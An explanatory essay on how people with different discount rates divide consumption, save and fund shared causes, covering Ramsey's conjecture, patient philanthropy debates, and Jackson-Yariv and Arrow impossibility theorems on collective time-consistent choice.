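The idea works if the planner instead takes the minimum of undiscounted utilities at each date and discounts that term at the lowest ρ in the population. Suppose the groups at 1% and 5% have equal influence, with η = 2 and a θ of only 0.1. Their consumption shares stay equal for about six years. The impatient group's share then declines, but it levels off at 32% instead of going to zero. The group rate still tends to 1%.

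A low long-run rate can therefore coexist with a substantial share for the impatient group, but this depends on the planner choosing to discount the claims of the worst-off at 1%. At 3%, the extra term would shrink relative to the patient group's welfare, and the impatient group's share would again tend to zero.

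## What happens when groups save and invest for themselves?

A planner who divides consumption efficiently eventually gives almost all of it to the most patient group. A market economy has no such planner, but people who differ in patience trade with each other over time. Impatient people borrow or sell assets to consume more now, and patient people lend to them or buy the assets. Over many generations, the patient could end up owning everything.

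### Ramsey's two classes

Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving with the conjecture that a society whose members discount at different rates would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Mitra and Sorger (2013) explain in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that his argument applied only to an economy that had already stopped changing. Becker (1980) proved the conjecture for that case in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

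Becker's economy has a fixed number of households that live forever and correctly foresee all future wages and interest rates. Each household earns a wage and may own capital, which firms rent. One household has a lower ρ than all the others. Nobody can borrow, so no household's capital can fall below zero. The result comes about as follows:

1. A household wants its consumption to grow when the interest rate is above its ρ, and to shrink when the rate is below it.
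2. As households save, capital becomes more plentiful and the interest rate falls. Once the rate stays below an impatient household's ρ, that household spends more than its income and runs down its capital.
3. The most patient household saves until the interest rate equals its own ρ.
4. At that rate, all the others would like to borrow against their future wages. Since they cannot, they own nothing and consume exactly what they earn.

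The interest rate, net of depreciation, therefore settles at the lowest ρ in the population, as it does in the planner's version.

Consumption ends up much less unequal than wealth. Suppose a patient group with a ρ of 1% and an impatient group with a ρ of 5% are equally large, capital earns 30% of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. The capital stock settles at five times yearly output, and the patient group owns all of it. But the interest rate is only 1%, so the patient group's income from that capital is 5% of output. The patient group consumes 40% of output, the impatient group consumes 35%, and the other 25% replaces worn-out capital. If only one person in 100 is patient, that person consumes about eight times as much as anyone else.

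The ban on borrowing protects the impatient households' later consumption because it stops them from selling their future wages. Mitra and Sorger contrast Becker's economy with one that Truman Bewley studied in 1982, in which people can make such trades. In Bewley's economy, everyone except the most patient consumes nothing after a finite time.

Neither result guarantees a low market interest rate, because Becker's economy does not grow. With productivity growth of 2% a year and η = 2, the Ramsey rule would again put the interest rate 4 percentage points above the patient household's ρ.

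Becker also did not prove that an economy starting elsewhere would reach this state. When households make decisions once per period, the economy can cycle or behave chaotically forever. In one example Mitra and Sorger cite, impatient households' capital repeatedly falls to zero but never stays there. In another, even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. But Mitra and Sorger show that if time is continuous, as in Ramsey's paper, every path leads to Becker's steady state, and the most patient household owns all the capital from some finite date onwards.

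### What stops the patient from owning everything

The groups diverge slowly compared with a human lifetime. In the planner's example with rates of 1% and 5%, the patient group consumes only 2.2 times as much as the impatient one after 40 years. Ramsey's result therefore depends on every generation of a family being as patient as the last and caring about its descendants as much as about itself. If patient parents often have impatient children, their savings will keep passing to heirs who spend them.

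Taxes can also stop the process. Suppose the interest rate is 5%, and the tax rate on income from capital rises with wealth. A family with a ρ of 2% stops accumulating when its tax rate on extra capital income reaches 60%, because its after-tax return is then only 2%. A family with a ρ of 4% stops at a tax rate of 20%. Both families can then own capital permanently.

Risk gives impatient people a reason to save too. Someone who might lose a job next year will want some savings even with a high ρ, so impatient households rarely run their wealth down to zero. A patient family can also lose its fortune through an unlucky investment.

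But patience may itself change, which can strengthen the divergence. *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi, 2019) models households that can invest in becoming more patient. Those that start with enough patience and capital invest more in patience and so save more, and their consumption keeps growing. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) shows that evolution can instead favour impatient players in games where people control each other's behaviour by threatening punishment.

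### Are patient people wealthier?

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers could link an experiment to official records of people's wealth. For *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper, Fehr and colleagues invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen at age seven. In 2015, 3,620 of them completed an online experiment with real payments. In each of five choices, participants had ten blocks of points due in eight weeks and could postpone any number of them for another eight weeks in return for 5 to 25% more. The researchers measured patience by the share of blocks each person postponed.

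From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third of participants ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution of their age group than the least patient third. The gap was about 215,000 kroner ($33,000), roughly half the median wealth in the sample. Education predicted a person's wealth rank about as well as patience did, and parental wealth predicted it about twice as well.

Patient people could be richer because they earn or inherit more, not because they save more. When Epper and colleagues controlled for 70 factors, including income, school grades and parental wealth, three quarters of the association between patience and wealth remained. Patience made little difference among people with few liquid assets. The theory implies this, because people who have run down their savings and cannot borrow all have about the same wealth, however impatient they are.

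Being rich might also make people patient. To check this, the researchers used a survey of 2,548 people born between 1952 and 1955 who had answered a question about time discounting at ages 18 to 21. Their answers still predicted their wealth ranks about three decades later.

These results support Ramsey's mechanism, but the effect is modest. A gap of 6 to 7 percentiles leaves many impatient people richer than many patient ones. The gap already existed in 2001, when the youngest participants were about 18 and had had little time to save, so family background may explain part of it. Even so, small differences in patience may matter for a whole economy. Epper and colleagues cite macroeconomic models in which a limited spread of discount rates greatly increases wealth inequality, bringing it closer to observed levels.

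*Discount rate heterogeneity among older households* estimates discount rates from changes in households' consumption, which the study reconstructs from their wealth and income. The better educated and more numerate households were less patient, the opposite of what most studies of younger people find. Patience may therefore not be a fixed trait that consistently separates one class from another.

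### Funding a shared cause

So far, each household has saved for its own consumption. The problem changes when people with different discount rates pay for the same thing, such as medical research or the protection of a forest, because each of them benefits from what the others spend. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models several funders who care about total spending on one public good at every date. Each has a fixed budget for the good and decides only when to spend it and how much to invest for later.

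If all the funders had the same ρ, it wouldn't matter whose money was spent first. When their rates differ, they specialise. In the simplest version, where everyone commits to a spending schedule at the start, the impatient funder pays for everything early on and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards.

An example with logarithmic utility (η = 1) shows how long the patient funder waits. Let B_I and B_P be the budgets of the impatient and patient funders, and let T be the date when the patient funder takes over.

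1. A sole funder with logarithmic utility spends a fraction ρ of its remaining fund each year. At date T, the patient funder therefore starts by spending ρ_P·B_P·exp(rT) a year, where r is the interest rate.
2. The impatient funder's spending grows at the rate r - ρ_I. To use up its budget at exactly date T, it must start at ρ_I·B_I/(1 - exp(-ρ_I T)) a year.
3. Total spending cannot jump at T. If it fell, the impatient funder would do better to save a little for later. If it rose, the patient funder would do better to start a little sooner.
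4. Setting the two amounts equal at T gives T = (1/ρ_I)·ln(1 + ρ_I·B_I/(ρ_P·B_P)).

The interest rate cancels out of the formula. The table uses discount rates of 1% and 5%, a combined budget of $100 million and an interest rate of 5%. The figures are a new calculation for this simple case, not Trammell's.

| Patient funder's share of the money | Years before it spends anything | Total spending per year until then | Patient fund when it starts spending | Value of waiting, as a multiple of its budget |
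|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | $3.0 million | $300 million | 19 |
| 10% | 77 | $4.6 million | $460 million | 50 |
| 1% | 124 | $4.96 million | $496 million | 216 |

The last column compares waiting with spending at the rate the patient funder would choose if its own ρ were 5%. The funder with $1 million would need $216 million to do as well by its own values if it had to spend at this impatient rate. This multiple grows as the funder's share of the money shrinks. Trammell finds that the relative gain from acting patiently typically has no upper limit as that share approaches zero. When nearly all the other money goes to the near term, a small patient fund provides almost all the spending in the distant future.

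This can lead to absurd results. In the example, the funder with $1 million would rather keep less than a hundredth of a cent and invest it for about 600 years than spend the whole million at the impatient rate. The calculation assumes that the fund earns a safe 5% throughout and that its managers never change their minds.

### Why the impatient funder gains from going first

The impatient funder can spend its money quickly because it knows that the patient one will pay for the later years. Suppose each has $50 million. If they commit to their schedules at the same time, total spending is $3 million a year for 36 years and then grows by 4% a year. Suppose instead that the impatient funder commits first, announcing that it will spend $3.6 million a year until its money runs out after about 24 years. The patient funder's best response is to start spending when that happens, at about $1.6 million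 in the first year.

Spending falls by more than half at the handover, but the impatient funder cares much less about spending then than about the extra spending early on. To the impatient funder, the change is as good as a spending increase of about 5% at every date. To the patient funder, it is as bad as a cut of about 8%. The patient funder could threaten not to take over in year 24, but if the impatient funder has already spent its money, carrying out the threat would only hurt the cause.

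The sudden handover is also inefficient. Total spending follows the impatient funder's discount rate until date T and the patient funder's rate after that. In an efficient plan, the implicit rate would fall gradually, and both funders could be better off. When funders can respond to each other's past spending, Trammell finds many possible outcomes, some of them efficient.

The results also depend on the type of public good and on how the impatient funder reacts to other people's gifts. Some donors mainly want to contribute something themselves, and may keep giving at the same pace whatever the patient funder does. For projects that need a fixed total before anyone benefits, such as a bridge, Bhattacharya, Tokovenko and Sardana (2017) find in *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good* that a large gap in patience changes how impatient contributors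 respond to what others give.

A patient funder that is rich enough can also pay the others to wait. In Trammell's earlier paper, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), the patient funder can subsidise its partners' future spending, for example by matching each dollar they save for later. Its best strategy is often to invest everything until it can afford the subsidies needed to produce its preferred spending schedule.

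### The case for patient philanthropy

The same reasoning leads some donors to ask whether to invest their money for decades or centuries before giving it away, an approach known as patient philanthropy. Trammell set out the case in a podcast by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…* American stocks have returned over 7% a year on average for the past century. At that rate, money doubles about every ten years and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred. Later donors will also know more, since a donor 200 years ago, for example, could not have known to pay for bed nets against malaria.

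Trammell uses land to show how cheap it is to buy claims on the distant future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so someone who buys land and leases it out for a century pays, on net, only about a tenth of the full price to use the land after the lease ends. If rents stay constant, this corresponds to a discount rate of 2.3% a year.

Whether a donor should wait depends on both investment returns and how fast the incomes of the people they want to help may be growing. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares the two rates. Global stocks have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the past 125 years, while income at the 10th percentile of the world distribution has grown by 2.62% a year over the past 35 years. With logarithmic utility, a donation does more good later as long as the investment return exceeds the recipients' income growth.

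The result is sensitive to η. For a small donation, waiting does more good if the return on the investment exceeds ηg, the discount rate given by the Ramsey rule with ρ = 0. According to a comment on the essay, the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes uses an η of 1.59. The next table shows how much good a donation does if the donor invests it for 100 years, relative to giving it now.

| η | With a 5.2% return | With a 1% yearly risk of losing the fund |
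|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 times as much | 4.6 times |
| 1.59 | 2.6 times | About the same |
| 2 | 0.9 times | 0.35 times |

With η = 1.59, a yearly risk of 1% is enough to cancel the benefit of waiting. A thousandfold return therefore makes the case for patient philanthropy look much more certain than it is.

Trammell's main argument depends on other people being impatient. If most savers have a positive ρ, the market interest rate includes a reward for waiting, which a perfectly patient donor does not need but can collect by investing. As in Becker's economy, this opportunity disappears once patient funds own enough of the world's capital to bring interest rates down to their own ρ.

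### Would the recipients agree?

In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025), Bouchard imagines a donor with $10 billion. The donor could invest the money at 7% and have $8.68 trillion for poor people in a century. But if the donor gives the money to poor people now, they can invest it at the same rate and end up with the same amount. If they would rather spend it on food and medicine, Bouchard argues, then giving now must be better for them.

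In a comment on Bouchard's essay, Trammell said that a donor should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than the recipients would like. He assumes that the recipients discount their own future welfare or do not care fully about later generations. He and Bouchard therefore disagree about whose discount rate should count. Bouchard defers to the people alive now, while Trammell gives more weight to unborn people, who have no say in how their ancestors spend the money.

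Bouchard also argues that saving lives may become much more expensive. Charities can now save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, so $10 billion would save at least 1.8 million people. If the poorest countries are as rich in 100 years as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion from investing the money would save only about 1.2 million people. At a return of 5.2%, the investment would save about 212,000.

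Bouchard acknowledges that these figures depend heavily on uncertain assumptions about growth. They imply that the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year for a century. If some large region stays poor, the cost there will rise much more slowly. Trammell's argument also requires only that giving would do more good at some later date, not necessarily in 100 years, as long as few other donors are saving for that date.

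Good opportunities may also disappear while a donor waits. As more money flows into global health, other donors may fully fund the best charities and leave only less effective ones. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* argues in reply that opportunities improved for a while. In 2015, GiveWell listed three charities it estimated to be 5 to 10 times as effective as giving cash, and by 2018 it listed seven at 5 to 15 times. However, three years are weak evidence about the next century. Some current spending, such as training researchers or persuading other people to give, is also a kind of investment, and its value may grow faster than stocks.

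### Will the money survive?

Rulers have often seized charitable funds that their founders meant to last forever, including many waqfs (Islamic endowments). *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* quotes Trammell's reply that the number of failures is misleading, because a single conquest could close hundreds of endowments at once. In his example, waves of expropriation arrive at an average rate of 0.5% a year, so an endowment has only a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The essay objects that most foundations don't survive even short periods, whatever their founders planned.

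Waiting can be worthwhile even if the money has a low chance of surviving. A 0.5% annual risk of losing all the money lowers an expected return of 5.2% to about 4.7%, which still exceeds the growth of the poorest people's incomes. Over 124 years, the longest wait in the example of the two funders, the money would have a 54% chance of surviving. But the risk would probably rise over time, because the strategy works by making a fund enormous, which also makes it a more attractive target. Bouchard expects governments to outlaw patient foundations that try to accumulate so much wealth and power, and thinks they would be right to do so.

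The law already limits this kind of saving. Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who notes that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so a foundation that earned 5.2% would hardly grow. In 2021, two American senators proposed payout rules for donor-advised funds too, which are accounts where donors set money aside for later gifts. Bridgespan (2026), a consultancy for non-profits, reviews a range of efforts to persuade major American donors to give faster voluntarily. A payout rule hurts a patient funder because it forces the fund to spend in the years when impatient funders are already paying.

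Later trustees might also change a fund's goals and run it for their own benefit, or they might follow its founder's wishes too faithfully. Wiblin and colleagues cite the Rhodes Scholarships, whose original rules restricted them to white Christian men. Strict rules protect a fund against selfish trustees but make it harder to correct the founder's mistakes, so a donor cannot eliminate both risks.

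A catastrophe could also end human life before anyone spends the money. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this every year. That adds 1 percentage point to both funders' discount rates in the earlier example, and the funder with 1% of the money would wait 95 years instead of 124. It would have only a 39% chance of ever spending anything. If the money could help prevent the catastrophe, the reason to spend it now would be much stronger, because it can't help once the catastrophe has happened.

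A less severe crisis may not justify spending a patient fund. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, Wiblin and colleagues asked Trammell whether patient donors should respond. He thought they probably shouldn't, because most of the damage would come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors would pay to limit it. He thought patient funds should wait for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they were rich enough to do more about crises like COVID-19.

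A more recent argument for saving depends on AI. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss a period in which AI would greatly speed up research and economic growth. They think donors who invest before then could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money, because markets do not seem to have priced in such a change. Donors could then pay for AI systems to research problems such as defence against biological weapons, so MacAskill and Davidson think most philanthropic money should be spent during that period rather than before it.

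For this argument to work, a donor must be right about AI when the market is wrong, but need not be more patient than other investors. MacAskill and Davidson caution that new wealth from AI could crowd out the donor's contribution, and that a richer world might have fewer good uses for the money. MacAskill also worries that spending large sums well may require years of practical experience that AI cannot speed up. Donors could limit changes in their own goals by irrevocably giving their money to independent foundations with binding constitutions.

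They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, but in Trammell's model the smallest patient funders gain the most from waiting, relative to their budgets. One possible reason is that a small donor can put everything into the best opportunity available today, while a billionaire who spent everything at once would soon have to fund worse ones. Trammell's small funder has no such opportunity, because impatient funders have already spent so much on the early years that another dollar would add little.

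## Can a group with mixed rates choose one common path and keep to it?

A planner can divide consumption between patient and impatient people but cannot divide the climate, so people with different discount rates have to settle on one common path. They may then struggle to keep to it, because they may prefer a different path when its later dates arrive.

### A reversal with two people

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple who share everything. Constantine gives each day half as much weight as the day before, and Patience gives it 0.8 times as much. They choose the option with the larger sum of discounted welfare across the two of them. If they can each have 10 units of welfare today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, they choose the 15, because the 10 units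 are worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 units are worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35. Neither would switch alone, because Constantine always prefers the earlier 10 and Patience always prefers the later 15.

Economists call this pattern present bias. It also appears with lower rates over longer periods. Suppose two equally large groups, with pure rates of 1% and 5%, own a forest. Cutting it down in year 50 would give everyone 1 unit of welfare, and cutting it down in year 100 would give everyone 2.5. With equal weights, the average discount factor is 0.34 at year 50 and 0.19 at year 100. Today, the earlier option is worth 0.34 and the later one 0.47, so the groups plan to wait. If they compare the options again in year 50, still with equal weights, cutting the forest down at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.86, so they cut it down then.

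### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Jackson and Yariv prove that other ways of combining preferences have the same problem as adding up welfare. They consider smooth collective utility functions that rank common consumption paths. The function must rank one path above another if everyone prefers it. It must also be time-consistent, which in their definition mainly means that adding the same period to the start of two paths never changes their order. If people's discount factors differ, any such function must use one member's discount factor. If nobody else shares that factor, the function fully reproduces that member's preferences, making the member a dictator.

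The proof has three main steps:

1. By a 1960 result of the economist Tjalling Koopmans, a ranking that is consistent in this sense has a single constant discount factor, δ.
2. If δ matches nobody's own factor, there is some change to the path that everyone would welcome but the ranking rejects. This violates unanimity.
3. So δ belongs to some member. A similar argument shows that the utility function must be that member's too, unless others share the same factor.

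To illustrate the second step, suppose the planner for Constantine and Patience compromises on a discount factor of 0.65. Consider a change that adds 41 units of welfare today, removes 130 tomorrow and adds 100 the day after. Someone with a discount factor d values it at 41 - 130d + 100d². This is +1 for both Constantine and Patience but -1.25 for the planner, who therefore rejects a change they both want. Because the expression is a parabola, the three amounts can be chosen to make it negative only in a narrow band around the planner's factor. The argument needs at least three dates. With two, the value would be a straight line in d, so anyone with a discount factor between theirs would also favor any change they both favored.

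A planner could instead use a discount rate that varies with the delay. Jackson and Yariv show that if everyone has the same utility function, such a planner must maximise a weighted sum of individual welfare to respect unanimous preferences. This sum is present-biased unless all the weight is on one discount factor. For example, when discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the combined factor after t periods is 1/(1 + t), which is gamma discounting with α and β both equal to 1.

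Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, reached a related conclusion for people who each have their own consumption. If social preferences satisfy Pareto efficiency, don't depend on the past and are time-consistent, they can be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Stationary means that delaying two options by the same amount never changes which one is better.

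### Why voting can cycle

The group could vote on the paths instead. Jackson and Yariv show that majority voting may produce no winner, so the voter with the median discount factor does not necessarily decide. In their example, three voters have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. Path A gives everyone the same amount in each of three periods. Path B changes these amounts by +1, -6 and +6, and path C by +2, -6 and +3. The table shows how much each voter gains or loses relative to A.

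| Voter's discount factor | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.25 |
| 1 | +1 | -1 |

The first and third voters prefer B to A, the first and second prefer C to B, and the second and third prefer A to C. Each path loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which path wins. With three or more voters who differ only in their discount factors, majority rule produces such cycles over some set of paths unless a majority share the same factor. The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), extends the result to non-dictatorial voting methods generally.

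The cycles depend on options that move consumption both earlier and later, as B and C do by taking from the middle period to add to the periods on either side. If any two options differ only by shifting consumption in one direction, either earlier or later, the cycles disappear. A vote on how much to spend this year, with the rest saved, can therefore have a clear winner.

### People who plan for others

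Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, report an experiment in which 60 subjects acted as planners. Each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three other participants. The choices did not affect the person choosing.

The researchers created discount factors artificially by setting what members earned for tokens of three colours, which stood for three dates. A member with a factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. In one pair of choices, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got 80 cents whatever happened.

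| Option | Payments in cents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens at date 1 | 105, 105, 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens at date 2 | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens at date 2 | 21, 95, 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens at date 3 | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

A planner who only wants the largest total takes the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later tokens in the second, and so shows present bias. Across choices of this type, three quarters of the subjects were present-biased, and only one of the 60 was time-consistent. Just under a third chose as pure utilitarians, who care only about the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality.

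The experiment is better evidence about how people balance totals against equality than about how they plan. Most subjects saw the final payments rather than the tokens, although control sessions with tokens gave similar results. Nobody had to wait for anything. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that testing time consistency requires asking the planner again after the first date has passed.

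*Fickle groups* (Chaudhry and Hussain, 2024) reports a field experiment with 425 female community health workers in Pakistan. The workers divided household visits between a day one week away and a day two weeks away, then made the decision again when the first day came. Each worker decided both alone and in a randomly formed pair. On the day itself, individuals assigned about 9% fewer visits to that day than they had a week earlier, and pairs about 13% fewer.

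Deciding together therefore made the workers less consistent, and differences between the partners' discount rates partly explain this. But the partner with the stronger present bias had the most influence, so the pairs' inconsistency came partly from one member who was already inconsistent. Combining constant rates of a few per cent a year would cause almost no reversal within a week. The study supports the theorem only weakly, because the theorem concerns people who are perfectly consistent on their own.

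### Kenneth Arrow's last theorem

Kenneth Arrow, famous for his impossibility theorem about combining individual preferences, described another impossibility theorem, about environmental policy, in the last week of his life. Milgrom (2024) completed the model and the proof in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*.

A finite number of dynasties share an environment. In each period they observe its state and take a joint action, which affects the probabilities of the next state. Milgrom makes these assumptions:

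- A policy specifies an action, or a lottery over actions, for each state. It takes no account of the date.
- Whatever the action, any state can follow any other with some positive probability.
- No two dynasties have the same discount factor.
- The chosen policy is efficient: in no state could an alternative make one dynasty better off and none worse off.

The conclusion is that every efficient policy is the favourite of a single dynasty, whom Milgrom calls the dictator. Write w_n for the welfare weight of dynasty n and δ_n for its discount factor. The proof runs as follows:

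1. For any efficient policy, there are weights under which it maximises the sum of w_n times each dynasty's discounted welfare.
2. Let m be the most patient dynasty with a positive weight. Seen from the start, welfare from the next period onwards counts δ_n times as much for each dynasty. After division by δ_m, the policy must therefore be the best continuation under the weights w_n·δ_n/δ_m.
3. The policy is the same in every period and any state can recur, so it must also be the best policy from the start under these new weights. Repeating the argument t times gives the weights w_n·(δ_n/δ_m)^t.
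4. For every dynasty except m, the ratio δ_n/δ_m is below one or the weight is already zero. As t grows, only the weight of m remains, so the policy is the best one for m.

The dictator is the most patient dynasty among those with positive weight, which may not be the most patient of all. An impatient dynasty's favourite policy can also be efficient if every other dynasty has zero weight. The theorem therefore rules out efficient compromise but gives no reason to favour the more patient dynasties.

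A policy that used the date could favour impatient dynasties early and patient ones later. The assumption about positive probabilities blocks an indirect way of doing this, because if no state could occur twice, the state would reveal the date. Milgrom defends excluding the date with Arrow's view that it should be irrelevant to environmental policy. But the assumption about probabilities is very strong, since it implies that a melted ice sheet could be whole again one period later. If some changes are irreversible, different dynasties can be dictators in parts of the system that cannot be reached from each other.

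Step 2 also requires the policy to be efficient compared with all feasible plans, including those that change over time. If the only alternatives are other policies that don't depend on the date, a compromise can still be efficient.

### A compromise that counts the years

Bahmani and colleagues give the example of two hotel owners, Alice and Bob, whose yearly discount factors are two thirds and one third. If they split everything equally, their best joint plan is to wait two years before expanding.

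At any date, waiting one more year costs Alice the equivalent of $0.67 million at that date and gains Bob $1.67 million. Discounted back to the first year, both amounts shrink as the date gets later, but Bob's shrinks faster. After one year, his gain from waiting again is worth $0.56 million and her loss $0.44 million, so they should wait. After two years, the figures are $0.19 million and $0.30 million, so they should expand. Because the hotel is in the same condition throughout, only someone who keeps count of the years can carry out this plan.

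Without a count, the owners can use a lottery. If they expand with a probability of one quarter each year, their combined welfare is $13.67 million ($10 million for Alice and $3.67 million for Bob), more than if they expand at once or never. The paper states the probabilities the other way round, but its total fits this version. Neither owner likes the lottery best, but no other policy that ignores the date would help one without hurting the other. Adding a tiny chance of accidental moves between the hotel's two conditions, to satisfy Milgrom's assumption, would not change this.

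A dated plan does better. If the owners wait exactly one year and then expand, Alice gets $10.33 million and Bob still gets $3.67 million. When dated plans are among the alternatives, Arrow's theorem means that for any compromise that ignores the date, some dated plan would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that there is always a welfare-maximising plan with two stages. For a limited number of steps, the action depends on the state and on how many steps have passed. After that, the plan follows the most patient person's favourite policy, with less patient people breaking any ties. A computer can find such a plan efficiently unless two discount factors are extremely close. Finding a good policy that ignores the number of steps is harder. Deciding whether such a policy can reach a given level of welfare is NP-hard, so no known method solves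 it quickly in every case.

### Letting social preferences depend on the date

Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv's theorem combines separate properties under the name of time consistency. They distinguish three:

- **Stationarity** concerns choices made at a single date. If the group prefers one option to another, it still does when both start a year later.
- **Time invariance** concerns the same choice made at different dates. The group ranks possible futures in the same way whether it is deciding in 2026 or 2126.
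- **Time consistency** means that a plan the group prefers today is still the one it prefers next year.

Any two of stationarity, invariance and consistency imply the third. A group whose members have different discount rates cannot have stationary preferences unless it ignores all but one of the rates, so it must give up either invariance or consistency. Jackson and Yariv assume invariance, so the group they describe must be inconsistent, but a group can be consistent if that assumption is dropped.

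Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of welfare is time-consistent only if the weights follow the updating rule described by Alcalá. That rule multiplies each person's weight by their discount factor every year. In the forest example, weights that start equal become 88% for the patient group and 12% for the impatient one by year 50. Waiting is then worth 1.36, compared with 1 for felling at once, so the group waits.

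Real households may behave somewhat like this. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. A single shared discount rate clearly failed to fit the data, while weights that shift in this way fit considerably better.

### Should the founding date bind later generations?

The shifting weights depend on when the plan began. For two groups with rates of 1% and 5%, a plan that starts with equal weights in 2026 has a combined rate of 1.07% by 2126. A plan that starts with equal weights in 2126 has a rate of 3% that year. If every generation starts a new plan with equal weights, the rate returns to 3% each time, and society never becomes as patient as its earlier plans intended.

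Millner and Heal use a story about twins to argue that the starting date can matter morally. Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. A planner with time-invariant preferences returns ten years later, ignores the past and divides what is left equally again. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha, because Ada has already had her share and the date of the inheritance is a natural point to start counting from.

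Their other example is an oil field whose revenue pays for public goods over many generations. Some citizens in each generation favour a high discount rate and others a low one. Millner and Heal expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, so they consider invariance a more realistic description, though they do not claim that it is also right.

Climate policy resembles the oil field more than the inheritance. Among the citizens of 2126, the impatient will not have enjoyed the cheap energy of 2026, and the patient will not have made the early sacrifices. Nobody can tell the impatient, as one could tell Ada, that they have had their turn. Fairness between people who have already received different things is therefore a poor reason to hold these citizens to the plan.

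A better reason to keep to the plan is that all sides can lose if everyone expects later governments to abandon it. Requiring unanimous consent for changes would prevent this, but it would also make a bad plan hard to replace. Rules that count later generations' own preferences from the start would make the plan depend less on when it was adopted.

How much this matters depends on whether the project's benefits rely on later governments. A forest or an investment fund delivers its benefits only if every government in between leaves it alone, while a nuclear waste store that needs no maintenance does so whatever later governments prefer.

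### Binding plans, committees and votes

In *Discounting by committee*, Millner and Heal (2018) model committees that cannot bind their successors. At each moment, a new committee decides how much of a public fund to spend, knowing that later committees will do the same. Its members share a utility function but disagree about ρ, and the range of opinion is the same in every committee.

If each committee maximises a weighted sum of its members' views and η is 1, the committees together behave like one person with a constant ρ. That rate is the weighted harmonic mean of the members' rates, which is the inverse of the weighted average of 1/ρ. If the members instead vote on current spending and anticipate later votes, they follow the plan that the median member would choose alone.

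The table applies these results to a $100 billion fund that returns 3% a year and has three equally weighted members, whose discount rates are 1%, 3% and 5%. It also shows a binding plan, chosen once to maximise the same weighted sum. The figures are new calculations of spending in billions of dollars per year.

| Years ahead | Binding plan | Utilitarian committees | Median vote |
|---|---|---|---|
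| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 36 | 16 | 3.0 |

Society's pure rate falls towards 1% only under the binding plan. The utilitarian committees act as if it were 1.96% forever, and the voters as if it were 3%. Disagreement about discount rates therefore need not make a society act more patiently over time, even if each committee discounts the distant future at a low rate when looking ahead from its own date.

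Millner and Heal show that a majority always prefers the voting outcome to the utilitarian committees' outcome, whatever weights the committees use. In this example, switching to voting benefits the member with a 3% rate as much as a permanent 8% increase in spending would, and the member with a 5% rate as much as a 24% increase. It harms the member with a 1% rate as much as a permanent 46% cut would, and the weighted sum of welfare falls.

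Voting can also raise that sum if most members are patient. With rates of 1%, 1% and 5%, the utilitarian committees act as if ρ were 1.36%, whereas the best constant rate by their own standard is 1.08%. Voting selects the median rate, 1%, which is closer to that best rate. Using economists' recommended values of ρ, Millner and Heal find that voting often does better by the committees' own standard.

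If a planner can make binding commitments, however, Millner and Heal (2014), in *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts*, find that an efficient planner always leaves people better off than voting does. This result cannot hold for a good that everyone must share equally, because voting already gives the median member their favourite path. Millner and Heal (2015), in *Collective intertemporal choice*, show that where a resource can be split up, property rights can improve on a planner whose preferences don't depend on the date. Fishing quotas, for example, let each owner fish at their own pace, but the climate cannot be divided into separately owned shares.

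Companies face a similar problem when their shareholders differ in patience. Cao, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates*, look for a dividend rule that managers would have no reason to abandon later. If the planner averages the shareholders' discounted payoffs, the firm pays out only when its surplus reaches a fixed level, which is higher when more shareholders are patient. For some other ways of combining the payoffs, no stable rule of this kind exists. Cao and colleagues cite Millner and Heal's paper on time consistency as showing that non-dictatorial group preferences are generically inconsistent, but that paper disputes this claim.

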